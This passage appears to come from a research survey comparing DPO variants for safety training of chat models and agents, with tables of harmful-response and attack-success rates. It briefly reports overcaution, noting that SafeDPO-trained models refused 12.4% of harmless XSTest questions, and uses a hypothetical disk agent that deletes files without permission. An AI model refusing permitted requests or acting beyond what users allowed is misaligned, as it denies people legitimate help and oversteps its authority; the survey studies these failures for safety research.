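For SecAlign and ToolEmu, the likelihood column needs one answer for the rejected example's exact wording and another for the mistake it shows, because a policy may often make that mistake while almost never wording it the same way. DPO directly lowers the probability of the exact wording. Whether the mistake becomes rarer depends on how far that change spreads to other ways of making it. SecAlign's lower attack rates indicate that the change can spread a long way, since the test injections and their expected answers did not appear in training.

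Plaut's 3,888 trajectories would allow a more direct test. They include many attempts at each task, so a researcher could pair each safe trajectory with several unsafe ones, some only one point less safe and others three. By also computing each trajectory's log probability under the policy before training, the researcher could vary the judged safety gap and the likelihood separately.

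## Tests of changes to the data and the loss

Filtering by CHES score or judged gap removes some pairs from training. Other remedies keep the pairs but change the preparation before DPO, the order of the data, the weight on each response, or the target margin in the loss. Researchers have tested several of these on chat safety data, but not on the safety of an agent's actions. The closest test is Chen and Yuille's, in which an anchor helped agents use tools correctly.

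### Training on both responses first

The squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected response is very unlikely, so Ren and Sutherland made such responses more likely before DPO began. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the chosen responses, as usual, and another on both the chosen and rejected responses. They then ran the same DPO training on both copies.

This warm-up weakened the squeezing. Other responses lost probability more slowly during DPO, and the probability of the model's top tokens dropped when DPO began. ChatGPT and Claude 3 then compared answers from the two models, and the table shows how often each preferred the model with the warm-up.

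| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the warm-up made the answers slightly worse, because the model had just learned to imitate the rejected ones. After DPO, the warm-up improved the answers, though the improvement was much smaller in Claude's ratings than in ChatGPT's.

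Mouiche and Bahi found less benefit when they tried the warm-up on Pythia-410M. The warm-up reduced the drop in the log probability of unrelated and scrambled text from 27.55 to 20.27, but the log probability of the chosen response still fell by 12.20, compared with 11.90 without the warm-up.

Supervised training on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO could make an agent less safe. Ren and Sutherland justify this method by noting that both responses to a question are often reasonably good, which is not true of wiping a home directory. If supervised training gives equal weight to two one-token actions, its optimum is to take each half of the time. An agent that wiped the directory 1% of the time would move towards doing so 50% of the time, and DPO would then have to reverse this. Wherever DPO failed to generalise, the agent would remain more likely to take the dangerous action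 than it was before the supervised training. Ren and Sutherland judged the general quality of answers and did not test for this. Choosing rejected actions that the policy already takes, such as deleting old files without asking, seems safer because these need no warm-up.

Zhang and colleagues also use rejected responses before DPO, in their work on vision-language models. They add this term to the supervised loss:

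λ × max(0, C − average of −log π(y−))

They say the term stops the model from suppressing rejected responses too far. But the term is positive only when the rejected responses are too likely, so it lowers their probability to a ceiling and then has no further effect. A ceiling would suit unsafe actions better than imitation does, but it cannot make an unlikely response more likely.

### Ordering safety pairs by difficulty

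Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept the DPO loss and changed the order of the pairs. They had the model answer each prompt before training, then used a small sentence encoder to compare this answer, ŷ, with both responses in the pair:

score = cos(ŷ, y+) − cos(ŷ, y−)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the encoder's vectors for two texts. A high score marks an easy pair, where the model's answer is already much like the safe response. A low score marks a hard pair, where its answer is closer to the unsafe response. "Hard" therefore roughly means that the model is likely to produce the unsafe behaviour. The score doesn't single out near misses. If the two responses have almost the same wording, their similarities to ŷ might be 0.80 and 0.78, and the score of 0.02 would put the pair between the clearly easy and clearly hard pairs.

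Their method, Staged-Competence, divides the sorted pairs into three stages, from easy to hard. Each stage begins with its easiest pairs and gradually makes harder ones available:

share of pairs available = √( (1 − c₀²) t/T + c₀² )

where t is the current step, T is the number of steps in the stage, and c₀ sets the starting share. The square root makes the pool grow quickly at first and then more slowly.

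After each stage, the current policy becomes the new reference model. This resets the implicit reward margin to zero, so every pair in the next stage starts with DPO's weight of β/2, even if earlier training had already separated its two responses. The reset also lets the policy drift further from the original model, because the loss no longer measures distance from that model.

Kumar and colleagues filtered their data before training, keeping only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, record only which response is safer, so a chosen response can still be unsafe. GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the chosen responses in that dataset unsafe. In Anthropic-HH, it judged 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. The researchers trained every method on the filtered pairs, using versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without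 their built-in safety behaviour.

The table shows how often the trained models gave harmful responses, averaged over the three models, three sets of harmful requests and three training runs.

| Training | Updates the reference model | Pool of pairs grows | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | No | No | 23.5% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | No | No | 19.3% |
| Three stages, random order within each (Curri-DPO) | Yes | No | 19.1% |
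| One stage with a growing pool | No | Yes | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Yes | Yes | 9.9% |

The growing pool accounts for most of the improvement. It also changes how often the model trains on each pair, since the easy ones stay available throughout a stage. Some of the benefit may therefore come from extra training on easy pairs rather than from the order.

Staged-Competence also reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. One reason may be that training changed more than the opening words. Between token positions 20 and 100 of an unsafe response, standard DPO lowered each token's log probability by an average of 3.3, compared with 9.0 for Staged-Competence.

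The models refused almost no harmless requests, and their scores on two tests of general ability stayed within about three points of standard DPO's, although in theory so much suppression should cause severe squeezing. Pushing rejected responses to very low probabilities evidently doesn't always damage behaviour. Kumar and colleagues report the margin between chosen and rejected responses, so we can't tell from their results whether the chosen ones became less likely.

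The method adds little computation, requiring one generated answer per prompt and some embeddings. Harmful responses fell by 24.8 percentage points for Qwen but only about 8 for each of the other models. In single runs on the Qwen3 family, the reduction grew with model size, from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion. For Yi, the researchers had to shorten each stage from five epochs to four because longer training reduced the quality of its answers.

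### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gradient-Gated DPO, acts directly on rejected responses that have become very unlikely. Let r+ and r− be the changes in the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses since the reference model. The method multiplies r− by a gate g:

loss = −log σ( β [ r+ − g r− ] )

g = σ( α(s − τ) )

Here s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the rejected response. Training recomputes the gate g as the policy changes but treats it as a constant when calculating each gradient. With the default values α = 50 and τ = 0.10, a rejected response with s = 0.20 keeps 99% of its term in the loss. At s = 0.10 it keeps 50%, and at s = 0.05 it keeps 8%. A second version of the gate uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities instead of the geometric mean. Its default τ is 0.005, and it always keeps at least 44%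 of the term.

The gate also keeps the push towards the chosen response from fading. In the earlier example, the log probability of the 300-token rejected response had fallen by 30 while the chosen one's stayed the same. With β = 0.1, DPO gives both responses a weight of 0.0047. If g is 0.1, the margin inside the loss drops from 3 to 0.3, and the weight on the chosen response rises to 0.043. The rejected response gets a tenth of that, 0.0043, which is almost the same as before, so the gate helps here mainly by strengthening the push towards the chosen response.

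The table shows changes in log probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH.

| Training | Chosen response | Likelihood gap | Unrelated and scrambled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | +14.45 | −27.55 |
| Two-response warm-up, then DPO | −12.20 | +8.86 | −20.27 |
| IPO | −0.95 | +8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | +7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate using the mean | +1.17 | +8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate using the 10th percentile | +1.30 | +8.90 | −3.86 |

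With the gate, the chosen response became more likely, as it did in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But Cal-DPO, an older method that steers the implicit rewards towards a fixed target, did almost as well here without detecting unlikely responses. A smaller likelihood gap can't fully explain these results, because the warm-up run also ended with a gap of about 9, yet the likelihood of its chosen responses fell as much as under DPO.

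Evidence that the gate improves the text itself is weaker. Judge models preferred the gated versions in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%, but the test used only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi did not test safety.

For an agent, the gate may stay open for the very actions that should close it. Suppose the first token of a 20-token destructive command has a probability of 0.001, and each later token has a probability of 0.95. The whole command has a probability below 0.0004, but the geometric mean is 0.67, so the gate stays open. The percentile version also stays open, because only one token in twenty is unlikely. Near misses tend to leave the gate open too, because most of their tokens are as likely as those of the safe action. A gate for agents would probably need to use the probability of the token where the safe and unsafe actions diverge.

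Zhang and colleagues use almost the same loss for vision-language models. Their version of g, which they call a cooling weight, is

w = σ( (ℓ − ℓ_floor) / τ )

where ℓ is the rejected response's average log probability per token, and τ controls how sharply the weight falls around the floor. They trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, mainly to write image captions. The rejected captions were slightly altered copies of the chosen ones, which GPT-4o wrote. On CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, the method scored 142.6 and ordinary DPO 136.9, averaged over five runs.

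The paper's abstract calls the cooling weight the main cause of the gains, but the ablations don't support this. MMMU and MMBench are broader tests of image understanding.

| Version | CIDEr | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 142.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |
| Fixed weight instead of a cooling weight | 141.5 | 73.6 | 88.3 |
| Very easy negatives left in | 137.4 | 73.4 | 87.4 |
| No smoothing before DPO | 137.6 | 71.8 | 86.3 |
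| Smoothing only, no preference training | 140.7 | 72.9 | 86.7 |

Adapting the weight added 1.1 points on CIDEr, while leaving out very easy negatives added 5.2. With the easy negatives included, preference training produced worse captions than no preference training. This is fairly direct evidence that very unlikely rejected responses can do damage. However, the same run did slightly better than no preference training on the other two tests, and none of the three tests measures safety.

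*CompassDPO* (2026) applies a related idea to safety data, but at the level of whole batches. It reduces updates that conflict with the direction safety training is already moving the model, and limits batches in which a few extreme examples dominate the update. On outside benchmarks, it had the lowest average attack success rate of the DPO variants compared. Rejected responses that are unlikely, or similar to the chosen response, could contribute to conflict between updates, but that conflict is a separate problem.

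### Balanced weights on safety data

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, weight the two responses according to how strongly each depends on the prompt. (They are a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who proposed DOOR.) They measure the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt and subtract its average uncertainty with the prompt. They call the result mutual information, I, and use it to set separate weights for the chosen and rejected halves of the loss:

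λ+ = 2 I(y−)^α / ( I(y+)^α + I(y−)^α )

λ− = 2 I(y+)^α / ( I(y+)^α + I(y−)^α )

The response with more mutual information gets the smaller weight. With the paper's setting of α = 1.5, if the chosen response has twice as much mutual information as the rejected one, the chosen response's weight λ+ is 0.52 and the rejected response's weight λ− is 1.48. A further scaling factor keeps the overall weight on the pair the same as in DPO.

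When a safety dataset was split in half by the size of the difference in mutual information within each pair, the half with larger differences produced larger reward margins. But Mistral-7B did better on two safety tests after training on the half with smaller differences, by 1.3 points on one and 4 on the other.

The main experiment used three 7-billion-parameter chat models, trained on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Half of the prompts were harmful, and for those the chosen response was always safe and the rejected one unsafe. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to StrongReject (a set of harmful requests) and to GCG attacks. CPO and SafeDPO are other preference losses, described below in the sections on anchors and offsets.

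| Training | StrongReject, Qwen2 | StrongReject, Mistral | StrongReject, Vicuna | GCG, Qwen2 | GCG, Mistral | GCG, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 47.1 | 67.5 | 97.4 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| DPO | 84.0 | 70.3 | 78.9 | 93.5 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| CPO | 83.7 | 51.4 | 70.8 | 89.1 | 49.3 | 16.8 |
| SafeDPO | 86.5 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 90.9 | 46.7 | 79.2 |
| Balanced DPO | 92.0 | 73.5 | 85.6 | 98.6 | 81.8 | 90.9 |

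Balanced DPO gave the best result in every column. It took 1.9 hours to run on Qwen2, compared with 1.5 for DPO. The reason it works is less clear. On Qwen2, the balanced weights alone raised the StrongReject score from 84.0 to 85.3, and the scaling factor alone raised it to 86.6. Together they raised it to 92.0, a gain of 8.0 points, although their separate gains add up to only 3.9.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the theory of displacement. Zhao and colleagues found that, for harmful requests, the safe response tended to have more mutual information. Balanced DPO therefore tends to weaken the push towards the safe response and strengthen the push against the unsafe one, while the gate does the reverse. By the gradient condition for displacement, Balanced DPO should make the safe response more likely to lose probability. The safe response may have lost probability to other refusals.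 Margins and benchmark scores can't settle this, so the experiment would need to track the likelihood of both responses.

### What anchors leave uncontrolled

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* in 2024, was an early attempt to stop the chosen response from falling. It subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β [ r+ − r− − λ max(0, −r+) ] )

The penalty is zero while the chosen response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. Once it is less likely, the push on the chosen response becomes 1 + λ times as strong as the push on the rejected one. That may still be too weak. In the earlier three-action example, the probability of asking falls unless 1 + λ reaches 3.41, so λ must be at least 2.41.

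A supervised anchor term is simpler, because it rewards the chosen response at every step. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, it kept refusal rates from falling but raised them less than CHES filtering did. CPO combines a preference loss with a supervised term, and it did worse than DPO in all six columns of the table above, which covers experiments by Zhao and colleagues. After CPO training, only 16.8% of Vicuna's responses to GCG attacks were safe, down from 75.4% before. CPO also removes the reference model, so the supervised term may not be the cause, but adding one clearly doesn't guarantee a safe model.

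An anchor acts on the probability of one response and does not directly control how the remaining probability is divided among the others. Suppose a developer trains the disk agent to prefer asking over wiping the home directory, and its policy changes as follows.

| Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Delete old files | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Wipe the home directory | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
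| Other | 0.09 | 0.0099 |

The chosen action has become more likely and the rejected one much less likely, so both the anchor and the margin have improved. But the agent now deletes files without permission more often.

An anchor limits the other actions only by leaving less probability for them. If the probability of asking reached 0.95, all other actions would share the remaining 0.05. Training might achieve a probability that high for a short decision, such as whether to set an "ask_first" field to "true". But that's unrealistic for the exact wording of a 200-token refusal, since many other wordings are just as good.

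Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, add a floor for the rejected response as well. Their loss has no reference model and consists of three terms:

- An anchor, with a weight of 0.1, raises the average log probability of the chosen response's tokens.
- A penalty applies mainly to tokens in the rejected response whose probability is below about 0.29, and grows steeply as they become less likely.
- A margin term pushes the responses apart until their average log probabilities per token differ by 1.5, then switches off.

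Three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters were trained on UltraFeedback, with SLIME and with DPO. On MT-Bench, which scores general conversation out of 10, SLIME beat DPO by 0.6 to 1.0 points on all three models. On the harder Arena-Hard, the differences were about as large as the uncertainty in the scores.

| Version, trained on Gemma3-4B | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| DPO | 5.15 |
| SLIME | 6.15 |
| SLIME without the anchor | 5.21 |
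| SLIME without the floor | 5.74 |

The anchor seems to matter most, since removing it almost eliminated the advantage over DPO. The value of the floor is less certain, because changing the exponent that controls its steepness from 2.5 to 2 or 3 lowered the score to 5.76 or 5.66, about as much as removing the floor. The method also adds seven settings to tune.

The floor could be dangerous in safety training. Afanasyev and Iov want to preserve rejected text because it is often fluent and partly correct, which is similar to the reasoning behind the two-response warm-up. But suppose the chosen action, asking, has a probability of 0.20, the rejected action, wiping the home directory, has a probability of 0.01, and each is a single token. Their log probabilities differ by 3.0, so the margin term is off. With the default settings, the floor then pushes up the log probability of wiping about 15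 times as strongly as the anchor pushes up that of asking. The margin term starts to counteract this only after wiping has become considerably more likely.

### Adding an offset to the margin

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, keep pressure on unsafe responses by asking for a larger margin. When a pair has one safe and one unsafe response, they subtract a fixed offset Δ from the implicit reward margin m:

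loss = −log σ(m − Δ)

The earlier derivation of DPO's gradient, with m − Δ in place of m, gives

gradient of loss = −βσ(Δ − m) × [ ∇log π(y+) − ∇log π(y−) ]

The offset therefore changes σ(−m) in the DPO weight to σ(Δ − m) but leaves the bracketed term unchanged. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *BSO* that the offset changes a pair's weight but not the direction of its update.

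| Margin m | No offset | Δ = 2 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

An offset of 2 multiplies the weight by 1.8 at the start of training and by 5.7 when the margin has reached 3, so it acts most strongly on pairs that DPO has already separated. With an offset of Δ, the difference in log probability between the two responses must grow by a further Δ/β before the pair saturates. With β = 0.1, that is 20 for Δ = 2 and 100 for Δ = 10, the value in Kim and colleagues' main experiments. Long responses can achieve this through small changes to many tokens. But for two one-token actions, Δ = 10 would require the odds between them to change by a further factor of e^100, so in practice such a pair would never saturate.

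Kim and colleagues prove that the offset doesn't change the optimal policy, because the ideal safe policy gives unsafe responses zero probability anyway. A real training run stops long before that point, so the offset still affects the result.

SafeDPO also swaps the two responses in a pair if annotators preferred an unsafe one to a safe one, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. With these corrections, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF gave a high share of harmless responses even without the offset. With Δ = 10, the share was 97.2%. To test the offset alone, Kim and colleagues added it to ordinary DPO without the swaps.

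| Training pairs | Harmless responses, no offset | Harmless responses, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| More helpful response chosen | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Same, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 50.5% | 62.1% |
| Less harmful response chosen | 76.8% | 93.9% |

With the helpfulness labels, some pairs have an unsafe chosen response and a safe rejected one. The offset changes sign for those pairs, so with Δ = 10 their starting weight falls from 0.5β to 0.00005β, which practically removes them. With the harmlessness labels, the offset doubles the starting weight of pairs whose responses differ in safety, while pairs of two safe or two unsafe responses keep their usual weight. Much of the benefit may therefore come from distinguishing useful pairs from useless or harmful ones rather than from the continued pressure.

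Zhao and colleagues' experiments are a better test of the pressure, because every harmful prompt in their data already had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. SafeDPO beat DPO by about 2 points on StrongReject with all three models, but it did worse against GCG attacks, by 2.6 points on Qwen2, 11.3 on Vicuna and 18.6 on Mistral.

Strong pressure can also make a model too cautious. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, SafeDPO refused 12.4% of the harmless questions, compared with 4% for DPO with harmlessness labels. SafeDPO gave harmless answers to all of the unsafe questions, compared with 81.5% for DPO. Kim and colleagues also found that an offset of 50 reduced helpfulness, and warn that very large offsets can cause training to degenerate.

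### When an offset helps

An offset is most useful when the reference model strongly favours the unsafe response. Let c again be the amount by which the reference model's log probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one. If c = 30 and β = 0.1, the margin must reach 3 before the policy ranks the two responses correctly. At that margin σ(−m) has fallen to 0.047, but an offset of βc, here 3, would keep it at 0.5. In general, setting Δ = βc turns σ(Δ − m) into σ(−β × likelihood gap), which removes the reference model from the loss. Pairs with a larger c would thus need larger offsets, but SafeDPO gives every safe–unsafe pair the same one.

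An offset could make displacement worse, because it strengthens the push on both responses equally. If the gradients from a near miss lower the safe action's probability, an offset of 2 makes that probability fall 5.7 times as fast when m = 3. If the rejected action is already very unlikely, the offset prolongs the pressure that causes squeezing. A developer who uses an offset should therefore track the safe action's probability, because the margin will keep improving even if that probability falls.

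Nguyen and colleagues show that SafeDPO belongs to a family of losses, and they recommend a member whose weight is proportional to R^(λ+1) + R^(−λ), where R = e^(Δ−m) and λ is positive. They chose it because it gives large weights to safe–unsafe pairs that are not yet separated, where R is large. But R^(−λ) grows when R is small, so the weight rises again after a pair has passed the offset. With λ = 0.5, a pair whose margin is 3 beyond the offset gets 2.2 times the weight of a pair exactly at the offset, compared with about a tenth under SafeDPO. The recommended loss therefore removes the protection that DPO's falling weight provides for rejected actions that have become very unlikely.

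In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) replace the single offset with one for each category of harm, and each offset adapts during training. They argue that treating all categories the same can produce a model that looks safe on average but remains relatively unsafe in a few categories. Results from Kumar and colleagues support this concern. After standard DPO, their models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of requests in categories that were rare in the training data, compared with 16.5% in common ones.

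For an agent, the categories might be deleting files, sending messages and making payments. With an offset Δₖ for category k, the factor in the weight becomes σ(Δₖ − m). A larger offset could direct more training to actions that remain unsafe, but a category can contain likely mistakes, near misses and blatant failures, which all get the same offset. If a category stays unsafe because its pairs cause displacement, raising its offset would strengthen the updates responsible.

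### Matching remedies to rejected actions

The entries about unlikely and similar actions combine test results with analysis of each loss, because few experiments separated the two.

| Remedy | Unlikely rejected actions | Similar rejected actions | Tested on safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-response warm-up | Makes them likely before DPO, which is risky if they are dangerous | No specific protection | No |
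| Staged-Competence | Usually trains on them early, as easy pairs | Changes when training uses them, not how their gradients interact | Yes, chat |
| Gradient gate, cooling weights | Weakens the push, but can miss an action with a single unlikely token | Little effect while most tokens remain likely | No |
| Balanced DPO | Does not target them | May increase the risk of displacement for harmful requests | Yes, chat |
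| DPO-Positive, supervised terms | Support the safe action but don't control which other actions gain | Can stop the safe action's fall if strong enough, but may also raise the near miss | Supervised terms only, chat |
| SLIME | Raises the probability of very unlikely tokens, which is risky if they are dangerous | The anchor supports the safe action, and the push apart stops at a fixed gap | No |
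| SafeDPO's offset | Prolongs the push, and so any squeezing | Strengthens and prolongs any displacement | Yes, chat |
| Cat-DPO's offsets | Same effect, at a strength that depends on the category | Same effect, at a strength that depends on the category | Designed for refusing harmful requests |
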